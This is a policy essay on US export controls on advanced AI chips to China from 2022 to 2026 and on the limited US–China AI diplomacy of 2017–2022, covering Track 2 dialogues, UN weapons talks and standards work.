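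Pax Silica also has some of the old weaknesses. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far beyond a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up shipments through Panama. He also notes criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out Canada, which had helped found GPAI.

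On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer and creating five working groups. The declaration imposes no legal obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Seven of the ten were on the T-12 list, and the others were Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. No EU country signed, not even the Netherlands, which belongs to Pax Silica and is home to ASML.

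China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form exclusive blocs in AI. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported this and called the pact's principles "feeble", citing a CSIS finding that many middle powers are joining every AI initiative rather than choosing sides. India, for example, hosted an AI summit in February 2026 whose final statement was supported by 86 countries, including the United States and China, and signed the San Francisco Declaration nine months later.

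## The October 2022 chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States went beyond its 2019–2021 blacklists of named companies and blocked sales of the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning three weeks earlier at Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

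The old policy let China buy better technology as the frontier moved. Gregory Allen reported in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the Biden administration intended to hold its limits constant instead. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and is twice as fast as the last. If the United States always keeps China two generations behind, Chinese buyers get chips a quarter as fast as the best. If it instead bans anything faster than today's best chip and never moves the limit, Chinese buyers start level but fall to half the best speed after two years, a quarter after four and an eighth after six.

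Sullivan also drew a lesson from Russia, where the United States and its allies had cut off much of the supply of chips after the invasion of Ukraine. He thought this showed that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. But every major chip-producing country except China had joined those controls, whereas the United States acted alone in October 2022.

### The rule, part by part

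The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, had five main parts:

- **Chips.** Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip above certain performance limits, or a computer containing one. Through the foreign direct product rule, this also applied to chips that foreign companies made with American technology.
- **Supercomputers.** Sellers needed a licence for a much wider range of goods if they knew the goods would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined this as a system capable of at least 100 million billion high-precision calculations per second in a space of about 1,200 cubic metres.
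- **Chipmaking tools.** BIS restricted certain advanced tools throughout China. It also restricted every item under its authority, down to ordinary spare parts, if the item was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips.
- **Components.** Chinese companies could no longer freely buy American parts for building chipmaking tools of their own.
- **People.** American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China, even if no American goods were involved.

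For factories, "advanced" covered most processors at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM chips at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND flash chips with at least 128 layers. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had only just begun mass production at 14 nanometres, so the limits affected an existing factory. Allen thought the United States was trying to shut that production line down.

BIS would normally refuse licences, but it promised to judge applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States and certain friendly countries. This mattered most to South Korea, whose chipmakers had invested heavily in China. BIS also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, so that fewer foreign factories could supply them.

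The new licence requirement for chips did not apply to sharing technology with Chinese engineers inside the United States. Without that exemption, American chip designers might have had to take some of their staff off important projects.

The parts of the October rule reinforced each other. On 1 September, news had emerged that the Commerce Department had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that this would help Chinese chip designers, who had struggled to win customers because Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market. Allen replied, in a piece published by CSIS, that the October rule closed off the alternatives. A Chinese company that designed its own AI chip could not have it made in Taiwan, because the factories there depended on American equipment. A factory in China would struggle to get the tools to make it, and a Chinese toolmaker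 would struggle to get the components.

### A speed limit for chips

A chip needed a licence only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. BIS measured arithmetic speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip performing 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would reach it, as would one performing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

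The limit for exchanging data was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share their results. A games console chip may be very fast, but it doesn't need such fast links to other chips, so the second limit let companies keep selling gaming chips.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 GB/s, so it needed a licence. As CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts, Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which does arithmetic just as fast but was legal to export without a licence because its links run at 400 GB/s.

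The slower links probably didn't hurt Chinese customers much. If a group of A100s spends 80 per cent of its time on arithmetic and 20 per cent exchanging data, a job that takes 100 hours would take 110 on A800s, because each exchange takes one and a half times as long. The slowdown is larger for systems that exchange data more often, but engineers can rewrite their software to exchange less data.

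### Military power or all of Chinese AI?

BIS justified the rule by saying that China was using AI and supercomputers to make faster military decisions, improve radar and jamming, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited China's mass surveillance and its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the controls to all of China because military–civil fusion made it hard to tell where a chip would end up. Allen cites a 2015 case in which the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds military supercomputers. The university obtained them anyway through shell companies and went on building some of the world's fastest machines. If officials can't separate military from civilian buyers, they must either accept such leaks or block sales to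 all Chinese buyers.

Allen concluded that the administration had chosen to refuse all Chinese buyers and also wanted to hold back China's commercial AI industry. He described a policy of "actively strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry". His account goes further than that of BIS, which said it wanted to limit AI only for uses that harmed American interests.

The chip test supports Allen's reading. Simulations of nuclear weapons generally need high-precision arithmetic, with 64-bit numbers, while AI can use much shorter ones. At 64 bits, the A100 performs only 19.5 trillion operations per second, for a score of 1,248, far below the limit. It needed a licence because of its speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The test for data links was also aimed at chips for large data centres, many of which in China belong to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. A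 government worried only about weapons laboratories would probably have written a different test, although the armed forces also use AI and might use a commercial company's model.

Allen thought the administration cared so much about commercial AI because it believed "the hype" about the technology's potential to transform the economy and warfare. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, agrees that the administration believed this but deplores the belief's influence. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that one can control AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. Researchers worried about the dangers of advanced AI had developed this idea to address misuse in general. According to Triolo, it became a policy aimed at China as people from these circles, particularly from CSET, gained influence in Washington.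 Many of them feared that whichever country first built artificial general intelligence would gain a decisive advantage over all others.

The public evidence for this motive in 2022 is indirect. BIS did not mention artificial general intelligence in the rule. Sullivan called computing a "force multiplier", but he used the same term for biotechnology and clean energy. But several officials who worked on the controls had studied AI risk or AI competition for years, and they acted almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release made the value of large AI models obvious. They probably expected AI to become far more important than it then was, though they may not all have expected a race to superintelligence.

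This rule fits the idea of securitization better than any other American measure up to 2022. BIS named a grave threat and imposed a countrywide restriction that normal trade policy would not have allowed. But the audience that had to agree consisted mainly of officials, because Congress had given BIS the necessary powers in 2018 and had exempted such rules from prior public comment. BIS also stretched its existing power to restrict Americans' support for nuclear and missile programmes abroad, reasoning that advanced chips could contribute to such programmes. An American technician therefore needed a licence to repair a machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the factory had no known link to a weapon.

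### Act alone or wait for allies?

The administration had consulted its allies but did not wait for them to adopt similar rules. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) set out the risks of this choice. If Dutch and Japanese companies supplied replacements for the American tools, China would lose little and American toolmakers would lose customers. Some critics also thought the United States was using up leverage it might need more in a later crisis.

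The United States had good reasons to impose the controls quickly. China was already buying chipmaking equipment far faster than its factories needed it, because it expected restrictions. Waiting would have weakened US leverage if China had used the time to find substitutes. Allies may also agree more readily to join an existing policy than to help design one that may never take effect.

The United States could restrict chips on its own because the foreign direct product rule reached nearly every advanced chip factory in the world. Chipmaking tools were harder to restrict because the rule did not fully cover machines made by the Dutch company ASML and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron, so the Dutch and Japanese governments had to impose their own controls.

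The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment within a year. Both governments reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023. In March the Netherlands announced limits on ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which took effect in September. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. Neither government named China as the target, and neither restricted its own citizens' activities in the way the United States had restricted Americans'. Triolo notes that both were still resisting limits of that kind in 2025.

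The United States acted alone without losing its allies' cooperation, but the delay in reaching an agreement with them gave Chinese factories time to buy more machines. China's share of ASML's sales roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023, partly because of these purchases. In September 2023, Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the limit the United States had tried to impose. SMIC had used immersion machines and printed each complicated pattern as several simpler ones, which is slower and wastes more chips than using the extreme ultraviolet machines that China couldn't buy. An earlier agreement with the Dutch might have prevented some of the machine purchases, though a long public negotiation would also have given Chinese companies more warning.

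### Four years of revisions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the chip test in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the data-link speed threshold, so the A800's slower links no longer exempted it. Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence. BIS also restricted weaker chips that were powerful for their size, because buyers could use more of them. It measured this density by dividing a chip's score by its area in square millimetres. The lowest tier of restrictions began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

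Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both sets of limits. The table shows how four of its chips fare under the two tests (the H20 and H200 came out after the first test had been replaced):

| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic score | Data links (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
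| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia had sold one such redesigned chip, the A800, for about a year before the government restricted it, and another, the H20, stayed on sale longer.

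In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit close to an AI processor and supply it with data. Slow data delivery wastes much of a processor's speed, and only three companies made this memory in large quantities. BIS also addressed a weakness in the limits on factories. CSIS describes two SMIC plants, one for older chips and one for advanced chips, linked by an overhead track that carried silicon wafers. Suppliers had been able to sell tools to the plant for older chips, although the two worked as one factory.

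Biden's last major rule, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, extended licensing for AI chips to most of the world. It divided countries into groups and limited how much computing power most of them could import. Most of its provisions did not take effect for exporters until 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that a 2023 rule still applied, under which the foreign branches of Chinese companies also need licences. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026.

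The second Trump administration has been much less consistent about what China may buy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, but in July it allowed them again as part of a bargain over rare-earth magnets. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the much faster H200 with case-by-case review. The chip had to be already on sale in the United States, and exporters had to meet certain conditions. The H200's score is more than three times the 2022 limit. Nvidia's newer, faster chips remained off limits, so American policy had moved back towards the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

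The controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. A company in Shanghai could train its model in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule against this. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify their end users, and sellers need additional licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). BIS wants to prevent companies based in what the rule calls "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences.

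On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment used to make them. The rules also limited the support that US persons could give to advanced chip production in China. The department justified the controls on national security grounds, citing China's use of advanced computing and AI in military modernization and surveillance. The chip restrictions covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which are used to train large AI models. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market whose slower chip-to-chip connection kept it below the control threshold. In December 2022, China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization.

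### How much computing power does China have?

The controls were meant to limit China's computing power, and the best available estimates suggest that China is far behind the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public data on more than 500 systems, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China about 15 per cent. Chinese companies have good reasons to hide their purchases, so the true gap may be smaller.

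Epoch AI used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei owns in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expected Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

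Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how researchers make such an estimate. They watched for moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside to work out when each building began to operate. They estimated its electricity use from the cooling equipment and its number of chips from company documents. The results are:

| Date | Computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
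|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Horinger's capacity quadrupled in 14 months, so the controls have not stopped China from building. But Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which would put Colossus 2 at well over a million H100 equivalents. China could have spread its chips over more sites, which would make this comparison misleading, but a country that wants to train the largest models has a strong reason to concentrate them.

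China does not seem to be short of buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimated that China's data centres of all kinds had a capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States, but warned that published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. If their figure is roughly right, China has over 40 per cent of America's data-centre capacity but, on the 2025 figures, only about a fifth of its AI computing performance. These two sources count different things in different years, but the contrast is what one would expect if good chips were the bottleneck.

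*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, said in 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem, and that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in AI adoption. These statements are useful because neither man had an obvious reason to flatter American policy, although companies that depend on scarce supplies sometimes exaggerate the shortage.

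Smuggling reduces the effect of the controls by an unknown amount. Investigators have found single orders worth more than $100 million. At Allen's price of $25,000 to $60,000 for a leading chip, such an order would buy roughly 1,700 to 4,000 chips, which is small compared with Horinger. Megaspeed's purchases may matter more, since Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. At the same prices, that would buy 200,000 to 480,000 chips, or fewer if the total included servers and other equipment. Nobody has shown publicly how many of them, if any, went to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, so chips could be useful to China without entering the country.

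### Chinese chips and open models

Many critics predicted that the controls would push China to make better chips of its own. Several Chinese chips now perform well by reported measures. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX's new Tiangai 300 outperformed the H200 on selected measures. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train them. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

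China can't make nearly enough chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and finds that Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times. Huawei is also still limited to 5-to-7-nanometre-class manufacturing processes.

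Software is another weakness. Programmers have spent years writing code for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and Chinese alternatives are unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still relied on Western hardware to answer most of its users' requests.

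These limits help explain why people fought so hard over the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million would match the computing power of 37 data centres like Horinger as of August 2026.

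China's best models were only three to ten months behind American ones in 2026, despite China having much less computing power, because its companies got more out of each chip and could learn from published American research. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on Nvidia H800s, which are similar to the A800 and could legally be exported to China until October 2023. Its success therefore shows both that the first version of the controls was too weak and that good engineering can replace some hardware. A shortage of chips may also limit how many people can use a model more than it limits the model's quality, as Wang's remark about adoption suggests.

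The controls may have encouraged China's turn to open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined how often programmers copied large language model software projects to work on them. Around major American policy events, the average rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

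This pattern fits the idea that scarcity encouraged efficiency and sharing, but can't prove that it did. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule and set off a worldwide rush into language models. Chinese companies were starting from a lower base and might have grown faster anyway, and China had been promoting open-source software since before the controls. Releasing open models is also an ordinary way for a trailing company to win users. Jin and colleagues describe their result only as an association.

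### The cases for and against

In 2025, Allen defended the controls by arguing that computing power was America's largest single advantage over China, and that without the controls the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. He rejected the objection that the controls spur China to become self-sufficient, replying that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. China became dominant in solar panels and highly competitive in electric cars without any American export controls in those industries. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to it, the memory-chip maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to replacing American technology.

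The YMTC example supports both sides of the argument, because the company acted out of fear of future controls. Allen concedes that the American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018 convinced Chinese leaders to pursue self-reliance much harder, and that the controls have both helped and hindered Chinese chip companies, in different ways and at different times. He argues that wanting to build advanced tools is different from being able to build them. That seems right for lithography, where China still lacks the newest machines, but it is less convincing for AI chips, where the loss of Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win.

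Triolo thinks the controls were a mistake from the start. He argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military, so the controls hurt medicine and ordinary business to guard against a speculative danger. He puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, not counting Chinese retaliation over minerals, and argues that the controls have blocked progress on AI safety rules. He also fears that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might attack Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips those companies use.

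A civilian company's model can be useful to an army even if the company has no military ties, particularly if anyone can download it. The estimate of industry losses is hard to check, and it may count sales that moved elsewhere. ASML's finance chief said in 2024 that the company's forecasts depended on worldwide demand for chips, whichever country made them. Triolo's fear about Taiwan is hard to reconcile with his view that the controls can't stop Chinese companies from keeping pace, since China would then have less reason to panic. Still, Beijing might overestimate the American lead, just as Americans have misjudged China's progress, and The Cairo Review article is right that such a mistake would be far more dangerous without regular talks.

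Allen and Triolo both have relevant interests. Allen helped run strategy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Schmidt's philanthropy paid for Allen's 2022 report. Triolo advises companies, some of which might gain from freer trade.

The dispute depends partly on when AI becomes transformative. The controls limit China most in the years before it can make enough advanced chips itself. If AI transforms the economy and warfare during those years, a large advantage in computing power could matter a great deal. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may have built a complete chip industry by then, and the United States will have given up sales and goodwill for a temporary lead. Triolo notes that some supporters now expect the controls to take a decade to produce a clear advantage, and he thinks artificial general intelligence will probably be close or already here by then. Epoch AI's figures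 weaken this objection because they show that the gap in computing power is already large.

Sales of the H200 could help settle whether the controls speed up China's chip industry. If Chinese companies buy it in large numbers and orders for Huawei's chips fall, the ban was protecting Huawei from competition. If Beijing makes companies buy Chinese chips anyway, Allen is right that its policy no longer depends on what America sells. Chinese officials gave some evidence for Allen's view in August 2025, when they discouraged companies from buying the H20 soon after the United States allowed its sale again. But the H20 was a deliberately weakened chip, and Beijing may have learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on a supplier that could be cut off again.

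BIS's official aim, to slow China's military modernization, is the hardest to test because nearly all the available evidence concerns commercial data centres and chatbots. The armed forces may need only a small share of the country's chips and can claim them first, so a severe commercial shortage might barely affect them. Researchers could look at Chinese military procurement for signs that the armed forces cancelled AI projects, delayed them or switched to slower chips after 2022.

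## Where the United States and China still met on AI, 2017–2022

When the Biden administration restricted chip sales in October 2022, American and Chinese officials had no regular bilateral meeting on AI. But since 2017 the two countries had discussed it at the G20, in UN talks about weapons, on a technical standards committee and in unofficial talks between experts. The usefulness of each forum depends on whether both governments took part, whether anyone discussed safety or catastrophic risk, whether the results could bind a government, and whether one side could use it to send the other an urgent message. This section leaves out groups that excluded China, and scientists who wrote papers together did not speak for their governments.

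### Principles at the G20 and UNESCO

On 9 June 2019, less than four weeks after BIS blacklisted Huawei, ministers from every G20 country endorsed a set of AI principles in Tsukuba, Japan. Trump, Xi and the other leaders welcomed them in Osaka later that month. The principles drew on the OECD's, and the G20 (2019) described them as "non-binding".

One of the five principles covers "robustness, security and safety". In the OECD's wording, AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks, a standard that could apply to a self-driving car or to anything larger. The ministers listed concerns about jobs, privacy, security, ethics and new digital divides, but did not mention war or AI that people could no longer control. The principles required nobody to change anything, which helps explain why both governments could accept them during a trade war.

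UNESCO's members, including China, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. They agreed that people should not normally cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and that nobody should use it for social scoring or mass surveillance. China agreed to this while running the surveillance system in Xinjiang, so a UNESCO recommendation evidently constrains a government very little. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, for reasons unrelated to AI, and did not return until July 2023, so UNESCO was not a forum for contact between the two countries in those years.

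### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

American and Chinese diplomats discussed autonomous weapons face to face in UN talks. In November 2019, the roughly 125 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for their use because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. States should also assess and reduce risks when designing and testing these weapons, and consider whether terrorists might acquire them.

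The principles don't oblige any country to give up a weapon. The convention could have produced something stronger, since its members had banned blinding lasers in a binding protocol in 1995. But they decide by consensus, and in December 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate new rules.

The United States opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. China said in April 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to do things their makers had not expected. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so the ban would not have affected most of what they were building.

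American and Chinese delegates met in Geneva for a few weeks a year at most, alongside more than a hundred other delegations. American diplomats could use these meetings to warn about machines that fire by mistake, but they would not have been the people contacted when such an incident occurred.

### Writing standards together

Engineers from the two countries worked together more closely than the diplomats did. In 2017, the main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, created a joint committee on AI called SC 42. It held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. The American standards institute ran the committee's secretariat, and the committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei.

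SC 42 dealt with definitions, data, and ways to judge whether AI systems are trustworthy and neural networks are robust. This was safety work, but it had little to do with catastrophes. The standards are voluntary, although World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on them.

Each country has one vote on SC 42, through its national standards body. China's is a government agency and America's is a private organization, so the committee was only partly a meeting of governments. It was also a place to compete. According to *Shaping AI's Future?*, an article on China's role in AI governance, Beijing wanted influence over technical standards for commercial advantage and international power. SC 42 approved a Chinese project on systems that organize expert knowledge, but international bodies had rejected many Chinese proposals for other technical standards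 early on because they were of poor quality.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The frankest discussions of military AI took place outside government, in what diplomats call Track 2 talks. In July 2019, at a forum in Beijing, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the security centre at Tsinghua University, about a dialogue on AI and national security. Fu led the talks with John Allen, the president of Brookings and a retired Marine Corps general, who headed the American side. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, paid for the talks.

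The teams met in Beijing that October, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. They kept the talks confidential until that December, when Fu and Allen (2020) described the agenda in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The experts had discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI weapons, how to keep attacks proportionate and under human oversight, what limits to place on training data, and how the two countries could help build international norms. The Chinese team suggested grading weapons on a five-level scale, from semi-automated to fully automated.

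Both teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Both worried that such weapons might fail in ways nobody understood, or act so fast that a conflict escalated before anyone could stop it. Allen stressed that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

Early in the dialogue, the American and Chinese teams each wrote memos on how they thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that these were perhaps the most useful documents. Those who wanted to rush military AI into service could argue that the other country didn't understand the dangers and would not be careful. A memo from the other side listing those dangers weakened that argument, although a memo written by a professor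 could not show that the professor's military would test its weapons properly.

The teams also worked through imaginary crises, many written by Jacquelyn Schneider, an American specialist in war games. In one type, an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident during a conventional conflict. Schneider did not say which country owned the weapon, so that neither team would simply defend its own side. When the experts met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Other scenarios covered AI-generated disinformation and the possible use of nuclear weapons. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices revealed what each feared.

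Defining terms proved harder than expected. An American and a Chinese expert may agree on a rule for "autonomous" weapons while thinking of different weapons, because Beijing defines the term narrowly. The teams recognized this problem early but did not publish a glossary until August 2024. For its first six terms, they compared the two governments' published definitions without trying to merge them, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

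The dialogue covered one kind of catastrophe, a war that begins or escalates because of an AI error. Its published agenda for these years did not include loss of control over very advanced AI. When the group discussed artificial general intelligence in public in 2025, its American moderator, Ryan Hass, said his Chinese colleagues had been more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or at all.

### Did officials listen?

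It is hard to tell what the experts' work changed in government. David Edelman, a participant and former official, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials don't have time for long studies and rely on outsiders for ideas. Track 2 also gives governments "total deniability", so they can adopt an idea or drop it. That deniability makes frank talk easier but the experts' influence almost impossible to trace.

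If the dialogue influenced official policy, the most likely case is the principle that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two teams came to agree on it, and Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation after leaving the Pentagon, said the group was proud of this. But the principle was not among the three points that Fu and Allen listed in December 2020, and the NSCAI had also advised Washington to adopt it. The dialogue may have helped persuade Beijing, which was harder to persuade than Washington, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

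Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua participant, acknowledged that each new round of sanctions made the meetings harder. The talks continued, and Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds of them since October 2019.

According to a commentary in China-US Focus, this kind of contact is an important foundation for official talks. That is fair, but the contact was not itself official. The Chinese and American experts could not commit their governments to anything, and neither government had appointed them to carry messages.

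### The official talks that lapsed

There is no public record of official bilateral talks on AI before 2023. In December 2020 Allen complained of a "marked absence of any sustained government-to-government dialogue" on AI and national security. In early 2024, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* still described official AI talks as not yet having happened. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold them (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), and the first took place in May 2024. Officials may well have mentioned AI earlier in meetings about other subjects.

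In 2013 the United States and China set up a working group on cybersecurity that included both militaries. China shut it down the next year, after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, according to PBS's *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014). A new dialogue on cybercrime began in 2015 without the armed forces. Lu (2017), in *China-US Cyberspace Relations in the Trump Era*, mainly blamed the indictments for the militaries' absence.

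The 2015 arrangement included a hotline for urgent cyber incidents. In October 2017, American and Chinese officials promised to make full use of it, according to Digital Watch's *First US-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue takes place*. The hotline was the closest thing to an incident line for software in these years, though it was not designed for AI, and it is unclear whether anyone used it later.

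When officials and academics from both countries met for a semi-official discussion in November 2017, the Chinese side still would not talk about military cyber operations. Segal (2017), in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, warned that the two countries had no clear thresholds or ways to signal their intentions, so a cyber conflict might quickly turn into a physical one. Much the same was arguably true of military AI.

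The broader strategic talks fared no better. Under Obama, senior officials met every year in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, whose security strand included defence officials and Chinese generals. AI would have fitted on that strand's agenda, although the strand was not the nuclear dialogue that Washington wanted and Beijing resisted. The two countries made nearly 1,000 commitments to each other between 2010 and 2016, and the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Engagement Revisited* (2021) concluded from an audit of them that the United States had benefited significantly.

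In 2017, Trump replaced the Obama-era dialogue with four new ones, each meant to meet annually. The Diplomat (2018) reported that each had met only once by October 2018. The diplomatic and security dialogue met again that November, after being postponed because of arms sales to Taiwan and a near-collision between American and Chinese ships. According to Carnegie Endowment (2021), the Trump administration abandoned that dialogue in 2019, and military exchanges fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year under Trump. Hass (2020) described what remained of the cabinet-level channels as a dialogue for maintaining trade relations. Biden reportedly had no plans to revive the Obama-era format.

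These talks broke down mainly because of disputes over hacking, Taiwan and trade. By the time AI became a serious subject for diplomats, most of the meetings where they might have discussed it had ended.

### From Taiwan to Bali

China cut further in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. CGTN (2022) lists eight measures. China cancelled three military channels:

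- talks between theatre commanders, who lead the forces in a region;
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks;
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which exist to prevent accidents at sea and in the air.

China also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants. AI was not on the list because there were no AI talks to suspend. The cuts came two months before the chip controls, so the controls can't have caused them.

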